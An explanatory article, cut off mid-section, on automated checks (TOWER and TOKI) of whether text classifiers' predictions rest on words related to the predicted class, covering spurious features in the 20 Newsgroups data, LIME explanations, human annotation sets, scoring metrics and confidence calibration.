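# Automated checks of whether a text classifier relies on words related to the predicted class

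## Right predictions made for wrong reasons

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Developers fit it to training data (texts whose right class they already know) and then measure its accuracy, which is how often it is right on similar texts that they held back. Accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier chose its answers. It may have picked the right class because of a header line or an author's name that happened to go with one class in the training data, and then it will do badly on texts where that coincidence doesn't hold.

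Developers can look for such cases by computing which words pushed a prediction towards its class and reading the list, but this takes a person's time for every prediction. In 2024, two overlapping teams of researchers presented TOWER and TOKI, systems that automate this check. Each system labels a prediction trustworthy or untrustworthy by testing whether the words behind it are related to the predicted class.

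### The newsgroup classifier

In the standard example of this problem, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 messages on 20 topics from internet discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts.

They then applied LIME, an explanation method they introduced in the same paper. LIME estimates how much each word contributed to one prediction by altering copies of the text and measuring how the classifier's output changes. It produces a short list of words, each with an importance score that measures how far the word pushed the prediction towards a class. For one post, the list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

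None of these words is related to religion or atheism. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word comes from technical message headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host". According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, almost every group in the collection can be distinguished by how often such headers appear. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may be absent in other data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) call the resulting decision rule a shortcut, meaning that the model learned it from the training data and it should not be expected to hold if the kind of text changes slightly.

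Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the link did vanish. They collected 819 web pages for each class and ran the same classifier on them. It got 57.3% right, against 50% for guessing. A second version, trained after many of the misleading features had been removed by hand, got 69.0% on the web pages. It scored lower than the first on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. The cleaned version was still almost twenty points less accurate on the web pages than on the posts, and headers are unlikely to be the only reason. The researchers found that even without headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted a lot. Another page of the library's documentation, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, warns that headers, signatures and quoted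 replies can make the task "too easy", and the library's loading function has an option to strip them.

A person rejects "Posting" at a glance because its meaning has nothing to do with atheism. To do the same, a program needs a number for how closely two words are related in meaning. In *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, the paper that presents TOWER, Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) compute this number from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm sets the numbers from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from the origin. It equals the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

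Suppose the arrow for "Christianity" is (1, 2, 2), the one for "church" is (2, 1, 2) and the one for "posting" is (8, −4, 1). These numbers are invented. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so these three have lengths 3, 3 and 9.

- For "church" and "Christianity" the products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Dividing by 3 × 3 gives 0.89.
- For "posting" and "Christianity" the products are 8, −8 and 2, which add up to 2. Dividing by 9 × 3 gives 0.07.

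The arrow for "posting" is three times as long as the other two, but the division cancels the difference in length, so only direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. Cho and colleagues looked up "Post" in an embedding model built from news text and got a similarity of 0.054 with "Christianity" and 0.065 with "Atheism". A program that treats such low values as a warning would have flagged the newsgroup prediction without anyone reading it.

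### Trust and trustworthiness

TOWER and TOKI both take their definition of trustworthiness from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), a paper for software engineers. The paper calls a system trustworthy to a given stakeholder in a given context exactly when (a) the system works properly in that context and (b) the stakeholder would be justified in believing so if they came to believe it.

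The phrase "works properly" is deliberately vague. In their view, a hiring system that meets every written requirement but treats applicants unfairly does not work properly. Condition (b) is a conditional, so nobody needs to actually hold the belief. The condition also makes trustworthiness relative to a person, so a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

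Trust, by contrast, is a person's attitude, and people can trust a system that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy. A judge may greatly trust a system that assesses defendants even though the system is racist. An elderly driver may distrust a very reliable navigation system, and may even know that it is reliable.

Under this definition, the newsgroup classifier's status depends on its use. It arguably works well enough for sorting the rest of the same archive, headers included, but it fails condition (a) outright for sorting web pages. This seems right, although it is awkward for anyone who wants to certify a classifier once for every use.

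Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) narrow the notion in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, the paper that presents TOKI. They first shorten condition (b), so that the stakeholder must actually have the justified belief. An engineer who holds all the evidence but has not yet made up her mind would no longer meet the condition. They then define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has plausible reasoning behind it. Cho and colleagues express the same idea when they describe trustworthiness as being "right for the right reasons".

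Kästner and colleagues thought that explanations could support trustworthiness because an accurate explanation gives a person understanding, which in turn gives her justification. But the definition for single predictions leaves out accuracy and requires a plausible explanation instead.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

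As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a system in which a second component, trained on human-written explanations, writes a reason for each of the model's decisions. Its output will tend to sound like a good human reason, but nothing guarantees that the model decided that way. The highlight on "Posting" is the opposite case: readers find it absurd as a reason for the label "atheism", but the drop to 57.3% on web pages is decent evidence that the classifier relied on such words.

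Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. The paper also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

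People also can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. A person who reads a list of highlighted words and calls it sensible has therefore judged its plausibility, even if she meant to judge its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't expect any method to be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and will differ from it on some inputs. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

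### Robust predictions

Software testers already have tools to check a related property, robustness. A prediction is robust if it stays the same after small edits that wouldn't change a human reader's judgment, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If robustness testing caught every prediction made for bad reasons, a separate check on reasons would be unnecessary.

Tung and colleagues argue that a classifier can predict correctly while relying on words unrelated to the class. Their example is a disappointed Amazon review, which a classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labelled negative with high confidence. LIME traced the prediction to words like "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers deleted some of these, the classifier switched to positive, although the review still contained "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up". Adding "back", "through" and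 "anything" to a favourable review also flipped its label. Yet TextAttack, a toolkit that automatically generates edits meant to fool a classifier, did not change the original prediction. Nor did the prediction change when the researchers replaced ten highlighted words by hand, for example "through" with "by" and "the" with "this".

Deleting a few function words is also a small edit, so the prediction in this example was robust only to the substitutions tested. Those substitutions replaced words that LIME had highlighted, and if the label depended on these words, one would expect replacing ten at once to have some effect. Perhaps the classifier treats "by" much as it treats "through", or perhaps the highlights missed part of what the classifier was using.

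The general point still holds, and the newsgroup data are a simpler example of it. If someone replaced words throughout the body of a post with synonyms, the header would stay the same. A test that edits only the body will presumably find the prediction robust, even though the prediction rests on "Posting" in the header.

Conversely, a prediction can be trustworthy in the narrow sense that it relies on words related to the predicted class, yet still be fragile. In another example from Tung and colleagues, a classifier labelled a review positive mainly because of "entertaining" and "unbelievable", which are reasonable grounds. Replacing "entertaining" with "humorous" turned the label negative, because "awfully" then outweighed what remained.

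### Which predictions the checks examine

Both systems exclude wrong predictions and divide the correct ones into those that rely on words related to the predicted class and those that rely on unrelated words. Cho and colleagues define a wrong prediction as untrustworthy, whatever words it relies on. Tung and colleagues add that when a prediction is wrong, the error should be examined before the reasons for it.

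Checking only correct predictions has two drawbacks. First, it leaves out reasonable mistakes, which a developer can learn from. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, and they thought that seeing this should raise a person's trust in the classifier even though its answer was wrong. Second, someone must know the right class in advance. This is easy with labelled test data, but Tung and colleagues also suggest running such checks on live systems in real time, where the inputs are usually unlabelled. A pass there can show only that the highlighted words suit the predicted class, which may be wrong.

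A pass also applies to only one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Tung and colleagues warn that even if most of the observed predictions are trustworthy, the model may not be. In the newsgroup data, for example, if "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, a reviewer who happened to sample only from the other 78% could see only sensible word lists and never see "Posting". Her sample would also come from the same archive as the training data, and it would leave out the wrong predictions, some of which may be wrong because a shortcut failed.

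Cho and colleagues average TOWER's outcomes over many test cases and treat the average as a measure of the model's trustworthiness. The average describes those test cases well enough, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of text, which are the ones people worry about.

### Scoring a check

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether its behaviour is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of making that decision the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that makes the decision automatically, and without one a person has to check the outputs by hand. TOWER and TOKI are called trustworthiness oracles after this term.

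An oracle can be wrong, so it needs to be scored against human judgments. Suppose human readers call 90 of 100 correct predictions trustworthy and 10 untrustworthy, a realistic imbalance given that 89% were trustworthy in the set that Cho and colleagues labelled. The oracle passes 81 of the 90 and flags 6 of the 10. Its sensitivity, the share of trustworthy predictions that it passes, is 81/90, or 0.90. Its specificity, the share of untrustworthy predictions that it flags, is 6/10, or 0.60. The G-mean is the square root of their product, here √0.54, or about 0.73.

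| Check | Trustworthy passed (of 90) | Untrustworthy flagged (of 10) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check above | 81 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The useless check that passes everything ranks first by accuracy, but its G-mean is zero because its specificity is zero and the G-mean is based on the product of sensitivity and specificity. In the older terminology of Barr and colleagues, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (a specificity of 1) and complete if it accepts everything acceptable (a sensitivity of 1).

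The G-mean has weaknesses too. The set has only 10 untrustworthy predictions, so changing the verdict on one of them changes specificity by 0.1 and can move the G-mean from 0.73 to 0.79. The G-mean also doesn't show what share of flags are false alarms, which matters to a developer using the tool. The check in the first row flags 15 predictions, and 9 of those are false alarms.

### The argument behind the check

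The case for believing an automated check rests on four premises.

1. The highlights are faithful: the highlighted words are the words the classifier used.
2. Embeddings measure relatedness: words that lie close together are connected in meaning.
3. Class-related words are legitimate reasons for predicting the class.
4. Human labels are the right yardstick for the check's verdicts.

The first three premises lead step by step from "these words lie close to the name of the class" to "this prediction rests on a legitimate reason". The premise about human labels is needed when someone offers a score like the G-mean as evidence that the check works, and it does not bear on any particular prediction.

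Cho and colleagues state that they assume faithfulness, and call the assumption reasonable because LIME performs well. An example from Bastings and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. They apply four common explanation methods to one sentiment prediction. One method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and one puts it in the middle. A check could therefore reach different verdicts on the same prediction depending on which method it used. Worse, if an explanation method simply picked the words in the text most closely related to the class name, the check would pass a great many predictions, whatever the classifier had done.

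Tung and colleagues note that relatedness is broader than similarity. "Desk" and "chair" are related but not similar, while "desk" and "table" are both. Relatedness also depends on context, since "bank" is unrelated to economics when it means the bank of a river. Embeddings reflect the contexts that words share, and opposites share many contexts. For example, GloVe, a common embedding model, places "expensive" near "cheaper". This seems to be a problem for sentiment classifiers, because their two class names are opposites and a word near "positive" may well be near "negative" too.

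A word can be related to the predicted class without being a legitimate reason for the prediction, even when the highlights and embeddings are both accurate. Bastings and colleagues recall earlier findings that classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". Such a rating is closely related to whether a review is negative, but a classifier that relies on it performs poorly when a reviewer gives no rating. Flagging a prediction for relying on unrelated words also assumes that such words are never legitimate reasons, a separate claim that needs its own defence.

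Whether human labels are the right standard for judging a check depends on the check's purpose. Tung and colleagues measure TOKI by its agreement with human annotators, which is the natural test if the aim is to replace a human reader. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, though, such labels record plausibility. A developer who wants to know which classifier will drop to 57.3% outside its own archive also needs evidence that the predictions with plausible explanations are the ones that stay correct on data from other archives.

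## How people judge whether a prediction rests on sensible words

To check a prediction by hand, a person reads the text, the predicted class and the highlighted words, then decides whether the words are a sensible reason for the class. *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (2019) describes a simple version of this, in which seven graduate students looked at LIME's word lists for 100 texts from two sentiment datasets. Each text came with two lists, one for each of two classifiers, in random order. The students gave each list a 1 if they found it coherent with the prediction and a 0 if they didn't. They also picked the list that better explained its prediction.

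TOWER and TOKI are also evaluated against judgments like these, so it matters whether classifiers whose highlighted words seem absurd to people fail on other data.

### Spotting a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks. They knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations from two newsgroup classifiers side by side, the original and one trained on cleaned data. After seeing six posts, with six highlighted words per explanation, they chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The right answer was the one trained on cleaned data, which had done better on the web pages.

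The experiment had four settings with 100 participants each. The highlights came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by an algorithm that tries to cover as many of the influential words as possible. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every setting. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better when the algorithm chose the posts. The benefit of the algorithm's selection is consistent with the concern that someone who reads a random sample may never see "Posting".

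This task is easier than the one TOWER and TOKI automate, though, because people can compare two lists and notice that the one containing "Posting" is worse. Someone judging a single prediction has nothing to compare it with.

In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers repaired the original classifier. Each worker saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to new workers. The first round produced 10 classifiers, one per worker, the second produced 50, and the third produced 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers judged words only by their meaning and didn't know that the web pages existed. This is fairly direct evidence that judgments of plausibility can track performance on other data, at least for a dataset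 with such obvious flaws.

The best-known of the experiments used pictures. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlight patches of an image instead of words.

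Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations helped the students see what the classifier was doing. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the study didn't include a good classifier, and the students might have become more suspicious of any classifier after a second look. The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Still, examples alone don't seem to be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup posts and never noticed the problem with the data.

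### Guessing what the classifier predicted

Someone's opinion that a word list is sensible is hard to check. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) instead used a task with a right answer. Crowdworkers read a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, guessed which class the classifier had predicted, and rated their confidence in the guess from 1 to 5. They had to guess the classifier's prediction even when it was wrong, and the instructions included examples of wrong predictions.

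Nguyen trained one small neural network on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism and another on film reviews. Five workers judged each item, for $0.03 per judgment. In total, 406 workers made 7,200 judgments on the posts, and 445 made 8,100 on the reviews. Nguyen tested LIME, word omission and a gradient method, with random highlights as a baseline. Word omission deletes one word at a time and measures how far the classifier's probability for the class drops. The gradient method calculates how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word's representation.

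| How the highlighted words were chosen | Right guesses, newsgroup posts | Right guesses, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| LIME with 500 altered copies | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Word omission | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Gradient | 79.0% | 85.1% |

People guessed more accurately when the highlighted words came from the gradient method. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words with random ones, the share of correct guesses on correctly classified positive reviews fell from 94.0% to 73.6%.

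But workers could also ignore the highlights, read the text and guess its true class. When the classifier is right, a worker who identifies the true class also gives the classifier's answer. For correct predictions of one of the two newsgroup classes, workers guessed right 66.4% of the time when ten random words were highlighted and 65.2% when the ten words were chosen by word omission. Nguyen therefore considers wrong predictions the most revealing, because the text then suggests a different class from the one the classifier chose, and workers can see this only from the highlights.

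Some highlights were too strange to help workers. In one film review that the classifier mislabeled as positive, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", names that happened to be associated with praise in the training data, and most workers guessed wrong.

Nguyen also shows that a faithful explanation can fail to be plausible to people. For each explanation, Nguyen deleted words in order of importance and recorded the share of the text deleted before the prediction changed. A small share suggests that the classifier used the highlighted words, so workers should guess better in those cases. They did on film reviews, although the rank correlations were small, between −0.08 and −0.28. For correct predictions of one newsgroup class, the correlation was 0.13, in the opposite direction. Nguyen notes that the classifier had picked up spurious features there, which may have confused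 the workers.

Tung and colleagues, who cite this work as "Dong 2018", turned the guesses into labels for testing TOKI. They kept only the classifier's correct predictions. A right guess with a confidence of 4 or 5 counted as a vote for "trustworthy". A right guess with a confidence of 1 or 2, or a wrong guess with a confidence of 4 or 5, counted as a vote for "untrustworthy". Each prediction's most common vote became its label, which gave 311 trustworthy and 47 untrustworthy predictions.

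This conversion keeps the guesses that are least informative about the highlights. If a worker reads a glowing review and confidently guesses "positive", that counts as a vote for "trustworthy", even if the highlighted words are "the" and "through". A correct but hesitant guess about a rambling review counts against the prediction, even if the highlights are fine. Being able to guess a prediction is also different from approving of its reasons. Someone who knows that this classifier links "Posting" with atheism would guess correctly and still think the word is a terrible reason for the prediction.

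### Asking annotators for a verdict

Cho and colleagues asked people directly whether predictions rested on sensible words when they built a test set for TOWER. They took popular pretrained classifiers for eight datasets, drew 1,000 texts from each dataset, and ran LIME and then TOWER on the predictions. From these 8,000 they randomly selected 501, with roughly a third for each TOWER verdict: trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined. They balanced the verdicts because they expected most predictions to be trustworthy and wanted to avoid a set with hardly any untrustworthy ones.

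Three of the paper's authors did the labelling, two for each text. Each annotator first guessed the class from the text alone, so that they had to read it properly. Then they saw the ten top words with their importance scores and chose one of the same three labels. If the two annotators disagreed, the third joined in.

Of the 501 predictions, 173 were excluded: 139 because an annotator guessed the class wrong, 15 because the three annotators gave three different labels, and 19 by mistake. Of the remaining 328, 293 were labelled trustworthy, 21 (6%) untrustworthy and 14 undefined. The untrustworthy share was this low even though the sample favoured predictions that TOWER had marked as doubtful. Fourteen of the 21 untrustworthy predictions came from the three datasets with the classes "positive" and "negative", and only one came from 20 Newsgroups.

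Tung and colleagues used a similar procedure to build their own set. They sampled 1,000 predictions from six datasets. Three trained participants guessed the class, looked at the prediction with LIME's explanation, and labelled it trustworthy or untrustworthy, with disagreements settled by majority. The researchers kept only the 245 predictions for which both the classifier and the annotators had the class right. Of these, 226 were trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy. The annotators tended to label a prediction untrustworthy when unrelated words had much higher importance scores than the other words.

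The sample lost three quarters of its texts, 755 in all. The six classifiers are between 75% and 96% accurate, so their errors should account for at most about 250 of these losses. If the rule explains the rest, the annotators misjudged the class of about 500 texts. TOWER's set lost more than a quarter of its texts for the same reason. Both sets therefore consist of texts whose class is obvious to people, and such texts probably contain more sensible words for a classifier to use than the average text does.

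Another set of verdicts comes from software engineering. Schulte and colleagues (2024) reviewed explanations of a classifier that decides whether an entry in an issue tracker, where developers record problems and requests, reports a bug. They scored each explanation +1, 0 or −1 on several criteria. Tung and colleagues used two of these criteria, which were whether the important words are clearly related to the prediction and whether the words are unambiguous. A prediction counts as trustworthy if its average score is positive and untrustworthy if it is negative. After a vote across annotators, 2,187 predictions were trustworthy and 45 were untrustworthy.

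Because the two scores are averaged, a prediction can count as trustworthy even if the reviewer did not rate the words as related to it. For example, scores of 0 for relatedness and +1 for clarity average to 0.5, which is high enough to count as trustworthy.

### Labels computed from marked passages

The two largest groups of untrustworthy predictions in TOKI's benchmark come from the datasets CAMS and HateXplain. CAMS contains social media posts about mental health, sorted by the cause of the person's distress, and HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech. In both, annotators marked the words or phrases that justified the right class. They did not judge any predictions or refer to any classifier's explanations.

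Tung and colleagues compared these marked passages with the words highlighted for a classifier's correct predictions. If E is the set of highlighted words and G the set of marked words, they calculate

explanation precision = |E ∩ G| / |E|,

which is the share of highlighted words that the annotators had also marked. A prediction is trustworthy if this share is at least 0.5. The rule yields 1,206 trustworthy and 739 untrustworthy predictions for CAMS, and 3,002 and 304 for HateXplain.

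Consider an invented post like those in CAMS: "I have barely slept since the company let me go in March, and I dread telling my parents." The class is "jobs and careers", and an annotator has marked "the company let me go". Suppose the explanation highlights the ten words "company", "let", "me", "go", "the", "slept", "since", "March", "dread" and "parents". Five of them are in the marked passage, so precision is 5/10 and the prediction is judged trustworthy. If the explanation highlighted "telling" instead of "the", which has nothing to do with jobs, precision would fall to 4/10 and the prediction would be judged untrustworthy.

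The importance scores also don't affect whether the list passes. If "March" has a score of 0.50 and the other nine words have 0.02 each, the original list still passes, even though the classifier has relied mostly on the name of a month.

The length of the marked passage strongly affects precision. If the annotator had marked only "company let me go", at most four of ten different words could have matched, so precision could not have reached 0.5, whichever words the classifier relied on. If an annotator marks 60% of a post, ten words picked at random from it will have an average precision of 0.6.

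In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) presented an early benchmark for comparing explanations of text and image classifiers with human markings. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) classes similarity to human explanations as a proxy measure and contrasts it with evaluation in which people carry out a task. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) objects that an explanation may differ from human markings because the explanation method is poor, the classifier is inaccurate, or the classifier reasons differently from people.

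A check on reasons should detect only the last of these, and different reasoning isn't necessarily bad reasoning. Restricting the set to correct predictions only partly helps with inaccuracy. The CAMS classifier is right on only 39.7% of posts, so some of its correct answers are probably lucky. This may be one reason why 38% of its predictions count as untrustworthy, far more than in any other set.

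Low overlap can also be normal. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applied eight explanation methods to one sentiment classifier and compared the words they highlighted with passages that people had marked in film reviews. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that people marked with the share of marked words that the method highlighted. Every method scored between 0.29 and 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are not comparable with a precision of 0.5, because F1 also falls when a short word list misses parts of a long passage. Eight quite different methods scored almost the same, which suggests that the score depends more on how people mark reviews, or on this particular classifier, than on the choice of method.

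The table puts the sets together. TOWER's set also includes the 14 undefined predictions.

| Set | What people did | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOWER's set | Judged the highlights | 293 | 21 | 6% |
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | Guessed the classifier's output | 311 | 47 | 13% |
| CAMS | Marked passages in the text | 1,206 | 739 | 38% |
| HateXplain | Marked passages in the text | 3,002 | 304 | 9% |
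| Software issues | Scored the highlights on set criteria | 2,187 | 45 | 2% |
| TOKI's own set | Judged the highlights | 226 | 19 | 8% |

All but TOWER's set belong to TOKI's benchmark, which Tung and colleagues describe as human-created ground truth for about 8,000 predictions (8,086 exactly). Of these, 65% have labels computed from marked passages, as do 1,043 (90%) of the 1,154 untrustworthy predictions. Only 3% of the labels come from people who were asked whether a prediction was trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that the existing studies don't label trustworthiness directly, so they collected their own set. But that set has only 19 untrustworthy predictions, too few to be strong evidence, and most of the evidence on whether TOKI catches untrustworthy predictions is about overlap with marked passages.

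### Agreement between annotators

If two careful readers often disagree about the same prediction, a program can't be expected to agree with both. Ribeiro and colleagues found reasonable agreement in the repair experiment. When the algorithm selected the posts, workers removed 200 words on average. Of these, 174 were removed by at least half of the workers, but only 68 by all of them.

Neither Cho and colleagues nor Tung and colleagues report a measure of agreement for their own labels. The only sign of disagreement in TOWER's set is the 15 predictions that received three different labels, and there is no count of how often the third author settled a dispute. In TOKI's own set, a vote of two to one produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

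Simple percentage agreement would reveal little about the annotators' reliability, because most labels are the same. In TOKI's own set, 92% are "trustworthy". Two annotators who each assigned that label at random 92% of the time would agree on 0.92² + 0.08² of the predictions, or about 85%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators who agreed on 90% of such predictions would have a kappa of only about 0.32.

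It also matters who the annotators are. Nguyen describes an email from the atheism newsgroup that the classifier confidently assigned to Christianity. The highlighted words included "seminary", "proofs" and "thanks", all more common in the Christianity group. Workers guessed atheism because, according to Nguyen, the words are not intuitive to lay people. Someone who had read both newsgroups for years might have guessed Christianity. The workers all came from Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom or the United States. Background probably matters even more for hate speech, where readers often disagree about whether a word is offensive. TOWER's set and TOKI's own set had three annotators each, so they can't show whether a different group would have given different labels.

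The annotators of TOWER's set had also helped to write the paper about it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators knew how the tool worked, and say that they tried to use only their intuition. The proportions of TOWER's verdicts in the sample were also varied so that no annotator could aim for an even split. If this knowledge affected their judgments, it probably made them pay more attention to whether words were related to the class name, which would have raised their agreement with TOWER. Agreement was poor anyway, so this possible bias is less of a concern than it would be had agreement been good.

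### What human labels cost

Both teams argue that manual checking is too expensive to do at scale. At Nguyen's rates, five judgments per explanation cost $0.15, or $150 for a thousand explanations, before platform fees. In the repair experiment, a round of ten explanations took 3.6 minutes, or about 22 seconds each, so one person would need 48 hours to check 8,000 predictions. That is tedious but possible for a classifier that will make important decisions, whereas a system that has to check every prediction as it is made can't rely on manual checking.

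Finding bad predictions takes much more work, because they are rare. With two annotators for each of 501 predictions, Cho and colleagues needed about 1,000 readings to find 21 untrustworthy predictions, or nearly 50 readings for each. If all three participants read all 1,000 predictions in TOKI's own set, each of its 19 untrustworthy predictions took about 160 readings to find. This explains why researchers reuse datasets with marked passages, where thousands of labels require only computation.

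### Language models in place of readers

A large language model could read highlights far more cheaply than a person. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tried this with a variant of the guessing task, using three smaller language models that answer questions about a passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a question and one model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer another question about the same passage. It predicted once without an explanation and once with one, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

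Across 1,204 pairs of questions, naming the most influential word changed the share of exactly right predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points. Adding a second and third word helped only a little. The researchers tried a different judge, DeepSeek-R1, on only one model, and it produced a similar ranking.

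This may be only weak evidence against checks that use word lists, because the task is very different from text classification. A single word is little help in predicting how a model will answer a different question, whereas a word like "terrific" largely explains why a review counts as positive. Nguyen had predicted that word highlights might be insufficient for tasks where individual words are not predictive.

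The experiment also replaces only the person who guesses, not the person who decides whether a reason is good. A language model could also judge whether the highlighted words are sensible reasons for the class, as Cho and colleagues did themselves, but it would be another automated check. Using its answers to score TOWER or TOKI would measure how well two programs agree, and someone would still have to compare the language model with human readers first.

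## Why a classifier's confidence says little about its reasons

Reading word lists is slow. Almost every classifier also produces a confidence score, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. If predictions made for bad reasons tended to have low confidence, a developer could skip the reading and flag every prediction below some threshold, without needing explanations or embeddings.

A classifier usually gives each class a score, which can be any number, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

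p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)),

where s(y) is the score of class y and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a review scores 1.7 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive". Then exp(1.7) is about 5.47 and exp(−0.5) about 0.61, so the confidence in "negative" is 5.47/6.08, or 0.90. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, here 2.2. Scores of 3.7 and 1.5 would give the same confidence.

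In the simplest classifiers, this difference is a sum of contributions from the words in the text. The word "boring" might contribute all 2.2, or "back" and "through" might contribute 1.1 each. The confidence is 0.90 either way, because the formula uses only the totals. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but they also produce one final score per class.

Language models can work as classifiers in a similar way. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compute a score for each label from the probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) that spell it, then apply the softmax formula to these scores. But a user can also ask the model to state its confidence, or sample ten answers and count how many agree, and these methods can give different numbers. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025),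 researchers have not agreed on how to turn a language model's probabilities into a score for deciding when it should abstain, even for classification prompts.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*). The standard measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.05. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and 28 are right, their gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

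A perfectly calibrated classifier can still rest on a spurious word. Imagine 1,000 newsgroup posts, half about atheism and half about Christianity, with "Posting" in 220 of them. If 218 of those 220 are about atheism, the proportions are roughly those that Ribeiro and colleagues found. The other 780 posts then include 282 about atheism and 498 about Christianity. Now take a rule that looks for nothing except this word:

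| Post | Prediction | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "Posting" | Atheism | 0.99 | 218 of 220 |
| Doesn't contain it | Christianity | 0.64 | 498 of 780 |

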